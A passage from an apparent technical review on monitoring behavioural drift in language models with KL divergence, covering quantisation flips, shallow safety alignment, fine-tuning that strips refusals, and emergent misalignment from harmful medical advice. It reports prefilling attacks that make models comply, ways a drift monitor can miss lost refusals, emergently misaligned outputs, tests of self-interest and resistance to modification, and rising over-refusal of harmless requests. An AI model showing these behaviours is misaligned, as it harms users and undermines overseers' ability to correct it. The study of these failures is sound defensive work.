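KL(original‖copy) tracked the flips closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU across the combinations of model and quantisation scheme. The published figures give a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy loss and flips, so accuracy loss also ranks the copies fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how many answers changed. An 8-bit copy of Llama 2 70B lost four times as much accuracy as the 4-bit GPTQ copy above but had half as many flips.

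It is less clear how much flips matter to users. When GPT-4 graded longer answers to 80 two-part questions, the original Llama 2 70B scored 7.4 out of 10 and its compressed copies scored 6.8 to 7.2. But the copy with almost no flips on MMLU also lost 0.2 points, and the SmoothQuant copy of the 13B model scored higher than its original despite flipping 8.7% of its MMLU answers. Dutta and colleagues treat flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, which may or may not make the answers worse.

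### Wide and narrow margins

Compression turns roughly as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, even though a wrong answer has to change to the one correct option out of four. To explain this, Dutta and colleagues looked at the margin, the difference in probability between a model's first and second choices. In Llama 2 70B, the margin averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so wrong answers are easier to change.

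That model answered 63 of every 100 questions correctly before compression. Its 4-bit bitsandbytes copy changed 5% of the right answers and 13% of the wrong ones, or about 3.2 and 4.9 questions. Half of the changed wrong answers became correct, more than the one in three expected by chance, probably because the correct option was often already the second choice. The copy therefore lost about 3.2 correct answers and gained about 2.4.

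Two shifts with the same KL can differ in whether they change the model's top answer. Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and the vetted checkpoint gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. If an update moves these to 0.83 and 0.17, KL(vetted‖updated) is 0.020 nats, and A remains the top answer. On another question, the checkpoint gives A 0.55 and B 0.45, and the update swaps these values. The KL is again 0.020 nats, but the top answer is now B. The first shift also matters if the software samples answers instead of always picking the most likely one, because B comes up 17% of the time instead of 10%.

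Total variation distance is more directly related to such changes than KL is. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

$$\mathrm{TV}(A,B)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x |A(x)-B(x)|$$

Total variation equals the largest change in probability of any set of outcomes, and Pinsker's inequality limits it. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proves that the top token can change only if the total variation is at least half the margin. For another token to overtake it, the top token's loss and the other token's gain must together cover the margin, and neither can exceed the total variation. Combined with Pinsker's inequality, this result guarantees that a top token with margin m stays on top whenever the KL divergence is below m²/2. That threshold is 0.32 nats for the first question above and 0.005 nats for the second.

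### From a KL value to a number of changed tokens

A developer who measures a divergence of 0.01 nats per token may want to know how many tokens that affects. Felicio studied this in 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The alterations included quantisation, pruning, removing whole layers and adding random noise to the weights. Each copy and its original scored the same text, either the original's own responses or Wikipedia articles, and Felicio counted the positions where the most likely token changed. These changes are not flips in the sense used above, because most tokens have no right answer.

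The share of changed top tokens was close to the total variation. The ratio between them had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. A total variation of 0.03 therefore means roughly 3% of top tokens changed.

For KL, the relation is approximately

$$\text{share of changed top tokens}\approx c\,\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where c ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text. At 0.01 nats per token, between 1.3% and 5.7% of top tokens change. The square root appears because a small shift in the logits moves the margin in proportion to its size, while KL grows with its square. Reducing KL to a quarter therefore only halves the number of changed tokens. Google's Gemma 3 models trained specifically for 4-bit use had 0.29 to 0.57 times the KL of ordinary 4-bit copies, but still 0.55 to 0.77 times as many changed tokens.

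The factor c varies mainly because KL is averaged over tokens before the root is taken. Suppose two texts of 100 tokens both average 0.01 nats. In the first, every token has a KL of 0.01, and any token with a narrow margin may change. In the second, one token has a KL of 1 nat and the rest have zero, so at most one token can change. Solutions to school mathematics problems are more like the second text, since most of their tokens are nearly certain, while Wikipedia articles are more like the first.

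Published KL values are of limited use for comparing copies of different models on different texts. Felicio took pairs of copies whose shares of changed tokens differed by at least 10%. When the copies came from different models and texts, the copy with the lower KL had the larger share of changed tokens in 10.8% of pairs. Total variation misranked 1.3% of pairs. For copies of one model on one text, KL misranked only 0.2% of pairs, which supports using it to monitor drift from one vetted checkpoint on a fixed reference set. Total variation can be computed from the same two model runs as KL, so the developer can report both.

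The ratio also stayed near 1 on new text. On Python code, it was between 0.98 and 1.05 for all eight models tested. Felicio had predicted this, although the predictions about KL mostly failed on code. In a further test on three new models, the ratio on code dropped to 0.91 for one of them.

The ratio applies only when both quantities describe the same token. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) compared the 7-billion-parameter model Teuken with a 4-bit copy. The total variation was 0.56, meaning that more than half of the probability on the first token after the prompt had moved. Yet only 4.8% of answers to common-sense questions flipped, and accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Those two results depend on which complete answer option the model gave a higher probability, not on the first token alone.

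### Better or worse

When an update changes the model's answer to the second question above from A to B, it corrects an error if B is right and introduces one if A is right. The KL is 0.020 nats in both cases. Accuracy on a whole benchmark can also move in either direction at the same KL. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma 3 4B that each had a KL of 0.10 nats on school mathematics and nearly the same share of changed top tokens. One copy lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

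Nikolić and colleagues express a benchmark score in terms of the size and direction of the change. If V of N answers flip, and a share f of those flips are improvements, then

$$\text{new score}=\text{old score}+\frac{V}{N}\,(2f-1)$$

If compression flips 100 of 1,000 answers between correct and incorrect, the score stays the same when half the flips are improvements, rises by 6 percentage points when 80% are, and falls by 6 when 20% are.

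They measured both parts on the 28 Qwen copies described earlier and on 41 copies of Devstral Small 2, a coding model with 24 billion parameters. The benchmarks covered coding, tool use, instruction following and mathematics. The table gives rank correlations with KL(original‖copy). "Nearest" means the 17 Qwen and 16 Devstral copies with the lowest KL.

| Correlation of KL with | Qwen, all | Qwen, nearest | Devstral, all | Devstral, nearest |
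|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of flips | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Share of flips that are improvements | −0.70 | −0.14 | −0.86 | −0.41 |
| Average score | −0.72 | 0.00 | −0.86 | −0.24 |

Even for the compressed models closest to the original, KL divergence indicates how many answers flip, but it hardly indicates whether they improve. When a model is badly compressed, most flips are for the worse, so a high KL divergence indicates damage.

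The evidence for the copies closest to the original is weaker than it appears in the table. Nikolić and colleagues set the KL cut-off where the correlation with the score stopped being significant, which partly explains the low correlations. They got similar results (−0.07 and −0.23) when they instead selected copies that kept at least 99% of the original's score. But the groups are small, and the 95% interval for the Qwen figure of 0.00 runs from −0.53 to 0.54. The 17 scores also lie between 0.707 and 0.731, so close that random variation in the benchmarks could hide a moderate correlation.

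KL on individual prompts did not predict failures well either. For five copies of the Qwen model, KL was on average only 8% to 22% higher on the programming problems they failed than on those they solved. Nikolić and colleagues also paired one copy with each of five others and looked at problems that only one of the two solved. Picking the copy with the lower KL on that problem was right 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. All five comparisons share one copy, which was further from the original than the others, so this rule probably picked the other copy most of the time. The result may largely reflect that the shared copy was good at programming.

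### From compression to training

Compression error is roughly undirected. Felicio found that it narrowed the margin at 50.4% of close positions and widened it at the rest. To model undirected error, suppose each token's log-probability receives a random error with a mean of zero, unrelated to which token is correct, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. The average log-loss rises by the average logarithm of the rescaling factor, which is also the average KL(original‖copy). Dutta and colleagues reported that such noise left perplexity at 5.70 even when KL reached 5.67 nats, but this is possible only without the rescaling. With rescaling, noise that produces a KL of just 0.20 nats should raise perplexity to about 7.0.

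Training pushes probabilities towards particular answers, so a large KL can come with a lower log-loss. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, put 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The number of improvements below follows from the reported number of answers that went from right to wrong and the change in accuracy.

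| Update | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 277 | about 260 | −0.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 to v0.3 | 234 | about 290 | +1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 365 | about 430 | +2.1 |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | 274 | about 520 | +8.2 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | 217 | about 640 | +14.2 |

Both Qwen updates flipped about 790 answers, but one raised accuracy four times as much as the other. These updates flipped 17% to 29% of all answers, while the quantised copies of Llama 2 13B flipped at most 8.7% on MMLU, an easier benchmark.

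KL still helped to locate the changed answers. Among questions that the old version had answered correctly, KL between the two versions' probabilities for the options separated new errors from the rest with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.99. Over all questions, the AUC fell to between 0.64 and 0.76. Every changed answer in the first group is an error, so the size of the change is enough to identify new errors. In the full set, a high KL may also come from a wrong answer that was corrected.

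The link was weaker for longer answers. On difficult mathematics problems, adding token-level KL to the new model's own confidence helped predict errors for three of the five updates. It rarely helped on school mathematics, and the programming tests had only 10 to 40 new errors per update, too few for firm conclusions. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. In three trials, signals based on comparing the versions identified 27% to 31% of the new errors. But using the old version also undid some improvements, so accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points.

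No comparable test has shown whether total variation matches the share of changed tokens after fine-tuning. Felicio explains the ratio near 1 by assuming that the logits change as if by random noise, and warns that fine-tuned models need separate checks.

Training can also improve a model's answers in one subject while making them worse in another. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after further training, in almost 30 combinations of model and training method. Teaching base models to follow instructions brought many improvements in mathematics, but the losses were largest on questions about culture and factual knowledge.

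Flip counts have their own sources of error. If a model answers 40% of four-option questions correctly before and after an update and guesses whenever it doesn't know, Harmon and colleagues' formula predicts that 12% of answers will flip in each direction by luck. A developer can estimate the flips due to luck by running the vetted checkpoint twice and counting the flips, as with the noise floor for KL. Harmon and colleagues also found that some coding models answered with a number where the test expected a letter, and these answers were counted as forgetting.

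To find the direction of drift, the developer needs to grade both versions' answers on at least part of the reference set. If improvements and losses were equally likely, the difference between their counts would have a standard deviation of about √V. For the Llama update, the difference is 18 and √V is 23, so the flips give no evidence of a change in overall accuracy. For the update from Qwen 2 to 2.5, the difference is 246 and √V is 28. When grading is expensive, the developer can start with the prompts that have the highest KL, where most flips are likely to be. The developer should also grade a random sample of the other prompts, because an answer with a narrow margin can flip even at a KL of 0.005 nats.

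## Base models and their chat versions: which words carry the divergence

Average KL can rise because a model has become chattier or because it has stopped refusing dangerous requests. Knowing which words contribute most to the divergence helps distinguish these causes. Researchers first studied this by comparing base models, which have only learned to predict text, with their chat versions, which developers have trained further to answer questions helpfully and refuse harmful requests. That training changes both style and conduct, and the base model is the fixed reference for the comparison.

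### Ranking the chat model's words

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues had a chat model answer 1,000 requests, always picking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and found the rank of the chat model's token in the base model's distribution. They called the position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower. This change in rank is known as token-distribution shift.

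For Llama 2 7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 14.5% were marginal. The remaining 7.8% is slightly more than the 5% to 7% that the paper gives for shifted positions across its three pairs. The other pairs were Llama 2 with Vicuna, a chat model built on it, and Mistral 7B with its instruction-tuned version.

The shifted tokens were largely stylistic, such as "Thank", "Hello", "However" and the start of "Remember". Most factual words were unshifted. KL also fell as the response went on, and soon after the fifth token the chat model's choice ranked, on average, among the base model's top five. By then the base model has the start of a polite answer in its context, and it continues in the same manner. A low KL late in a response therefore means that the two models continue the same text similarly, but the base model might not have written that text itself. Given only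 the prompt, it may repeat the question or make up new ones.

Lin and colleagues concluded that chat training mainly teaches a style, while the knowledge comes from the base model. As evidence, they showed that some base models, given a written instruction and three example answers, matched or beat their tuned versions in graded comparisons. But the tokens they count as stylistic include "sorry", "cannot" and safety disclaimers. Refusing a dangerous request is a matter of conduct as well as style, so the result doesn't show that chat training leaves conduct unchanged.

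Token ranks and KL can give conflicting results, as with the changed top tokens in compressed models. If the chat model gives a token a probability of 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.3 but still ranks it first, the position counts as unshifted, even though KL(chat‖base) there is about 1.1 nats.

### The first few tokens of a refusal

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) looked only at harmful requests. They had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safeguards removed write harmful answers to 330 requests, then computed KL(chat‖base) at each position of those answers for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. In both pairs, KL was much higher at the first few tokens than later. They call this shallow safety alignment because the training mostly changes how an answer begins.

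Llama's chat model began 96.1% of its refusals with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's began 96.7% with "I am unable". Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, the answers it generates during reinforcement learning hardly ever contain the beginning of a harmful reply, so training rarely penalises it for continuing one.

Whether a model gives a harmful answer depends heavily on its opening words. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the same constraint reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. The Llama chat model normally refused all of the requests, but it gave harmful output in 42.1% of cases when its answer had to begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when it had to begin with the first forty.

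In the same paper, Qi and colleagues made a measurement much closer to drift monitoring. They fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples and computed KL(updated‖vetted) on the updated model's own responses, with the original chat model as the vetted checkpoint. The divergence was again largest at the first tokens. Six training steps raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

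They then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on changes in token probability that was strong for the first five tokens and weak afterwards. The model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. This is better evidence than the KL curves because it shows that keeping the first few tokens' probabilities close to their original values largely preserves refusals. However, a model trained this way may well have learned to continue a harmful answer while rarely starting one, and a monitor that checked only the first tokens would miss that.

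### Position or the word itself

The first tokens might diverge because they come first, when there is the least context to predict what follows. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of position from that of the word. They took 500 responses that Qwen3 0.6B had written to harmful requests without an instruction to refuse, then compared the model's predictions on those responses with and without that instruction. The KL divergence at each position, averaged over the two directions, peaked within the first ten tokens and declined after about the thirtieth.

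For each token, they took the average KL where it occurred and subtracted the average expected from its positions alone. Suppose "Sure" occurs 30 times at position 1, where the average KL over all responses is 0.8 nats, and 10 times at position 20, where it is 0.2 nats. The expected average is then 0.65 nats. If the actual average where "Sure" occurs is 3 nats, the excess is 2.35 nats.

For the ten tokens with the highest KL, position accounted for less than half of the divergence. These tokens included "Here", "Sure", "Certainly", "Title" and the double asterisk that marks bold text. After a harmful request, a heading is often the first sign that the model is complying.

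The split is only approximate. Fu and colleagues picked the ten tokens for their high KL, and a token needed only 15 occurrences to qualify, so chance will have inflated some of the excesses. The excess can also understate a word's effect. If every response began with "Sure", the average at position 1 would be the average for "Sure", so the excess there would be zero even if the word mattered a lot. The experiment compares the same weights under two instructions, so it shows where an instruction to refuse takes effect, which may differ from where safety training does.

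### Different training, different words

In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) repeated the ranking method on models trained to reason through problems derived from programming contests. Their starting models had already received chat training, so the comparison is more like one between a released model and its update.

| Comparison | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
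| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Before and after supervised training | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Before and after reinforcement learning | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

After supervised training, the shifted words included "requested", "allowed" and "grid", which come from the wording of the training problems. After reinforcement learning, they included "count", "sum" and "determined". Zhang and colleagues infer that supervised training taught the models how to sound and reinforcement learning taught them how to calculate. Word counts are weak evidence for this, since "count" and "sum" are also common in such problems. The amount of training also differed, with supervised training running for about 1,500 steps and reinforcement learning for 190 steps at a fifth of the learning rate.

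Still, a model's abilities can change substantially when few tokens shift and the average KL is low. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3 8B's accuracy on held-out problems of the same kind from 41.2% to 52.2%, while supervised training raised it to 44.5%. If 0.2% of tokens shift, a 1,300-token response contains two or three shifted tokens.

In models that write out long reasoning before answering, divergence isn't confined to the early tokens. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter models. The share of positions where their top tokens differed fell to about 0.2, then rose to about 0.3 and stayed there. Most disagreements came at the start of a sentence, on words such as "Wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Size alone doesn't explain this, because a 1.5-billion-parameter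 reasoning model agreed closely with the large one throughout.

### Safety training that reaches further into the response

Shallow alignment results from how developers trained these models, and different training changes how KL varies with token position. Qi and colleagues further trained the Llama chat model on 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal, sometimes after as many as 100 tokens. KL from the base model then rose at later positions in harmful answers. When forced to begin with forty tokens of a harmful answer, the model produced harmful output in 4.5% of cases, down from 57.0% before the extra training.

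In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to assess a request's safety in their written reasoning before answering. KL(aligned‖base) stayed high far into the response on safety data and stayed low on general data, which they take as a sign of deep alignment. But the training also teaches the model to assess the request, name the malicious intent, refuse and offer something safer, in that order. Following this template would keep KL high at every step even if the model decided to refuse in the first sentence. The models also resisted attacks that disguise a harmful request, which is better evidence of deep alignment but can't be seen in a KL curve.

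Where a drift monitor should measure KL therefore depends on the vetted checkpoint. If that checkpoint can abandon a harmful answer halfway, an update might remove this ability but leave the opening refusals intact. Stored refusals and most fresh responses would show almost no sign of the loss. The developer can detect it by adding partly written harmful answers to the reference set and measuring KL at the next tokens, much as Qi and colleagues did.

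### How a change of tone hides a lost refusal

Suppose an update lowers the probability of refusing a dangerous request from 99% to 50%. The change happens at one token, and after either choice the two versions continue identically. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{updated}\,\|\,\text{vetted})=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}=1.61$$

nats. Over a 500-token response that is 0.003 nats per token. If the same update makes the model's tone slightly warmer, at 0.02 nats per token, the tone adds 10 nats. The table shows how several measures respond, assuming that the change of tone is spread evenly over the response.

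| Measure, in nats | Warmer tone only | Warmer tone and lost refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over the response | 10.0 | 11.6 |
| Mean per token | 0.020 | 0.023 |
| 99th percentile of tokens | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Highest token | 0.02 | 1.63 |

A developer who reads 0.023 nats per token instead of 0.020 is unlikely to suspect that the model now complies with dangerous requests half the time. If these requests make up 5% of the reference set, the lost refusals raise the overall mean by only 0.00016 nats per token, which is below the noise floor of many 16-bit systems. The increase is even smaller when measured on stored responses from the vetted checkpoint, because KL(vetted‖updated) at the deciding token is only 0.64 nats.

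### Positions, extremes and separate prompts

Plotting the average KL at each token position makes the lost refusals visible again. If the decision whether to refuse always falls on the first token, dangerous requests average 1.63 nats there and 0.02 elsewhere. The peak shrinks if the decision's position varies. When decisions are spread evenly over the first 50 positions, each of those positions averages only 0.052 nats, and when they are spread over all 500, every position averages 0.023. For a reasoning model, it also makes sense to count positions from the start of each sentence and from the start of the final answer.

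Another weakness of the curve is that the average at position 300 includes only responses at least 300 tokens long. If refusals end early, the later part of the curve covers only the other responses. The curve can then rise or fall because the mix of responses has changed, so the plot should show how many responses each point averages.

Upper percentiles can be used without guessing where the change will occur, but the usual ones may not be extreme enough. One token in 500 is 0.2% of the response, so the 99th percentile misses it and only the maximum reveals it. Even the maximum fails if the change of tone is concentrated in a few tokens. Five greetings and connecting words at 2 nats each also add 10 nats, and the maximum is then 2 nats whether or not the model has lost refusals. The experiments on chat models suggest that style does tend to change in this concentrated way.

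Extremes are also noisier than means. The highest of half a million per-token KL values will be large even for an unchanged model, so the maximum needs its own noise floor, measured on the same number of tokens. Percentiles of per-token KL don't sum to a sequence-level KL, so they can't be used with Pinsker's inequality to bound the change in behaviour. High values are most useful for choosing which passages to read.

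Reporting safety prompts separately stops other prompts from diluting their KL, but the rest of each response still dilutes the divergence in its opening tokens. Separately reporting the KL over the first ten tokens of responses to dangerous requests addresses both problems. In the example, this figure is 0.18 nats per token, compared with 0.02 for the change of tone alone.

A set of dangerous requests alone misses some failures. Sun and colleagues' reasoning models diverged little from their base on general data, yet safety training made them refuse many harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Across three tests, the rate of such refusals rose from 4.7% to 47.7%, or to 22.3% when the training also included harmless requests. Neither ordinary questions nor dangerous ones would reveal this, so the reference set needs a separate group of harmless requests that look harmful.

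### Style that steers the answer

Excluding a list of known style words from the calculation could remove important divergence, because some of those words also signal whether the model will comply. "Sure" is a pleasantry before a recipe, but when it precedes instructions for a weapon, it reflects a decision to provide them. Greetings and refusals can also occupy the same position, so excluding the openings of responses could hide a change in how often the model refuses.

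Suppose a vetted checkpoint and its updated version both go on to comply 2% of the time after opening with a refusal, and 90% of the time after any other opening. The vetted checkpoint opens with a refusal in 99% of its answers, so it complies in about 3%. The updated model opens with a refusal in 50% of its answers and complies in 46%. The two models differ only in how often they open with a refusal, so all of the KL is at the opening, and if the developer excludes that token from the measurement as a matter of style, the measured KL is zero.

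Grouping words is safer than deleting them. Suppose the vetted checkpoint begins with "Sorry" 60% of the time, "Unfortunately" 39% and "Sure" 1%, and an update changes these to 20%, 79% and 1%. KL(updated‖vetted) is then 0.34 nats. If the developer counts "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" as one outcome, the KL falls to zero, which is right if both words lead to the same refusals. If "Sure" instead rose to 50%, the grouped KL would still be 1.61 nats. Grouping also separates changes of answer format from other changes in a first-token reading.

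Someone has to choose the groups, though, and familiar words come to mind most easily. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, supervised safety training brought several openers such as "Sure" closer to what the instruction to refuse produced, but it shifted formatting marks and variant spellings much less. A developer who excluded the double asterisk as formatting would have lost one of the tokens that best indicated compliance.

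A KL therefore can't be split into one part for style and another for disposition. The forced openings show that a few words can decide the rest of an answer, but the model trained to break off harmful answers can abandon a harmful opening. How much an opening affects the rest of the answer depends on the model, and an update can change it.

To measure this directly, the developer can give both versions dangerous requests, have each continue from the other's opening words, and grade the results. If the updated model complies 3% of the time when it continues from the vetted checkpoint's openings and 46% of the time from its own, the change lies in how it begins its responses. If it still complies 40% of the time from the vetted checkpoint's openings, its behavior later in the response has changed as well. Grading takes more work than computing the KL divergence, but a few hundred requests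 would be enough to tell 3% from 40%.

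## Models trained on harmful medical advice: divergence and changed dispositions

Training a model to give bad medical advice can change how it answers questions that have nothing to do with medicine. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour after fine-tuning, where both the prompts and the misaligned content fall outside the subject of the training data and the change isn't just a loss of ability. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then told users to electrocute themselves and advocated the eradication of humanity. A drift monitor ought to catch this kind of change, because it is hard to predict from the training data where it will appear.

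Medical questions are convenient for studying emergent misalignment because each can have two plausible answers, one correct and one subtly harmful. Researchers can train two copies of a model on the same questions and change only the answers. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, did this with Qwen 2.5 7B and 5,400 questions. They tested the original model and both trained copies on eight open-ended questions unrelated to medicine, each in three formats. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The original model gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time. The rate was zero after training on correct advice and 19.8% after training on harmful advice.

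### Keeping the harm narrow with a KL penalty

Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), tried to train a model to give bad medical advice but otherwise behave normally. They could do this only with a KL penalty that kept the model close to the original on other subjects. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, broad misalignment is easier to learn because it takes a smaller change in the weights and is a more stable solution. After a little further training without the penalty, the harm spread to other subjects again. A company that trains its model continually would therefore have to keep such a penalty in every update.

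Kaczér and colleagues tested a KL penalty as a defence for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. These companies may not know which data is harmful, so the researchers computed the penalty on the fine-tuning data itself. At each token of a medical answer, the training loss adds λ times the KL divergence between the current model and the original. For example, a harmful answer might always continue with a token to which the original model gives a probability of 1%. With KL(current‖original) as the penalty, the loss is lowest when the current model gives that token a probability of 99.6% for λ = 0.1 or 28% for λ = 1. A weak penalty lets the model learn consistent patterns in the data but still discourages other changes.

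| Strength of the penalty, λ | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.8% |

With λ = 0.1, the penalty also reduced broad misalignment by about 90% after training on insecure code, harmful legal advice or harmful security advice. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the medical data, it lowered the rate from 35.4% to 2.5%. The anchor penalty improved behaviour on other subjects even though its prompts covered only the subject of the training data.

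The experiment is also evidence that KL, measured on suitable prompts, responds to a changed disposition. If training could have made the model broadly misaligned without raising KL on the medical answers, penalizing that KL would not have prevented the misalignment. At λ = 0.1 and above, part of the improvement may come from the model learning less from the data. That does not explain the result at λ = 0.03 well, because broad misalignment fell by half there while harmful medical advice stayed as common as before. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and the first column is based on only eight distinct questions.

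The same penalty can block harmless learning. Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task in which the symbols change meaning, so that a plus sign might stand for multiplication. Accuracy on the altered versions reached 30% to 38% with ordinary fine-tuning but stayed at 0% or 1% with the penalty. On questions in Faroese, however, a language the model had hardly seen, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a smaller model's accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without a penalty, to 88% at a penalty strength of 0.1, and to 78% at 0.3. It fell to 61% at a strength of 1.

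KL can't distinguish a harmful new behaviour from a harmless one that departs equally far from the original model's outputs. Choosing training data carefully can separate the two better. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in 5% of ordinary instruction data, selecting examples that misaligned models predicted badly. Broad misalignment fell to 1.5%, and the model still learned the narrow medical behaviour.

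### The missing comparison with correct advice

When a KL penalty works, it shows that KL rises when a disposition changes, but monitoring also requires distinguishing that rise from the one harmless training causes. To test whether the two can be distinguished, researchers would train one copy of a model on harmful answers and another on correct answers to the same questions, then compare their average KL from the vetted checkpoint on a fixed reference set. We found no study that does this. Without one, a developer cannot tell how much of the KL measured after medical training is due to harmful answers and how much any medical training would cause.

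Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made the closest KL measurement in *DataShield*. They ranked examples from ordinary instruction data by how strongly each would push a model towards compliance, fine-tuned models on examples from the top or bottom of the ranking, and computed token-level KL from the original model on harmful requests. The KL stayed small after training on low-risk examples and was much larger after training on high-risk ones, especially at the first few tokens. This is encouraging for using dangerous requests as reference prompts. But the high-risk answers were longer and came more often from brainstorming and open questions, while the low-risk ones were mostly short classifications and extractions, so some of the extra KL may come from learning to write long, open-ended answers.

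Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, ran a properly matched experiment but measured changes inside the model instead of KL. They took prompts about extreme sports with dangerous answers, had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each, and fine-tuned four models on either the dangerous or the safe answers, with three random seeds. Dangerous answers led to misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, and safe answers to at most 0.46%. Yet in Llama and Qwen, training on safe answers shifted these internal measurements 72% and 65% as far as training on dangerous ones did.

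If KL on outputs grew with the square of such a shift in internal activations, as it does for small changes in the weights, safe training would produce about half the KL of dangerous training. This is a guess, because nobody seems to have reported the experiment and output probabilities may not follow activations that closely. Still, the estimate suggests that a KL threshold could separate the two cases only if the developer already knew how much KL a harmless update of the same size usually causes.

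Nghiem and colleagues could separate them because they recorded more than the size of the shift. For each of seven traits, such as honesty and power-seeking, they found the direction in the model's activations that distinguishes instructions to show the trait from instructions to show its opposite. They then ran 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction. A monitor based on these measurements missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints on three datasets not used in its training, while one based only on the overall size of the activation shift missed 24%. Both monitors needed training on earlier fine-tuning runs with known misalignment rates, and the trait monitor missed far more when the researchers applied it unchanged to a larger Qwen model.

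In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) found the same lack of specificity with medical advice. Training Qwen on correct advice shifted its internal reading for power-seeking, and the harmful content added a further shift about half as large. Yet the model trained on correct advice did not behave in a more self-interested way.

Correct advice isn't a perfectly neutral control either. In Kaplan's experiments, training on it lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's by 31 points when Qwen answered without reasoning. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, and there were only 35 harmful requests. If the results hold up, a high KL after correct medical training would not be entirely a false alarm, because training on unobjectionable data can still weaken a safeguard.

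### Known doses of harmful advice

Kaplan measured dispositions by grading answers and did not compute KL. The study is useful here because Kaplan made known changes to a disposition and reported how small a change the study could have detected. Kaplan fine-tuned two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions from a dataset by Turner and colleagues, varying the share of harmful answers in the training data from none to all while keeping the questions and the amount of training fixed.

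Thirty questions tested self-interest, meaning whether the model chooses options that expand its own resources, access or role beyond what a task needs. Another thirty tested whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question had six wordings, giving 180 prompts per disposition. A separate language model classified the answers. Kaplan defined drift as the change in the share of aligned answers relative to the model trained only on correct advice.

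Every comparison pairs the two models' answers to the same prompt. Kaplan computed confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, because the six wordings of a question form a cluster.

A null test, the counterpart of the noise floor for KL, compares two independent samples of answers from an unchanged model. The differences should centre on zero, because drift in the share of aligned answers can be positive or negative. For self-interest, 2 of 40 comparisons gave a 95% interval that excluded zero, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers, and only 2% to 16% came from the classifier. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better classifier.

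The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change the test would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level and 0.84 for the 80% chance of detection. For Qwen with reasoning, it was about 3 percentage points on self-interest. It was between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen without reasoning and for Llama, whose answers varied more.

The table gives the drift in self-interest, in percentage points. Negative values mean fewer aligned answers.

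| Harmful share of the training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
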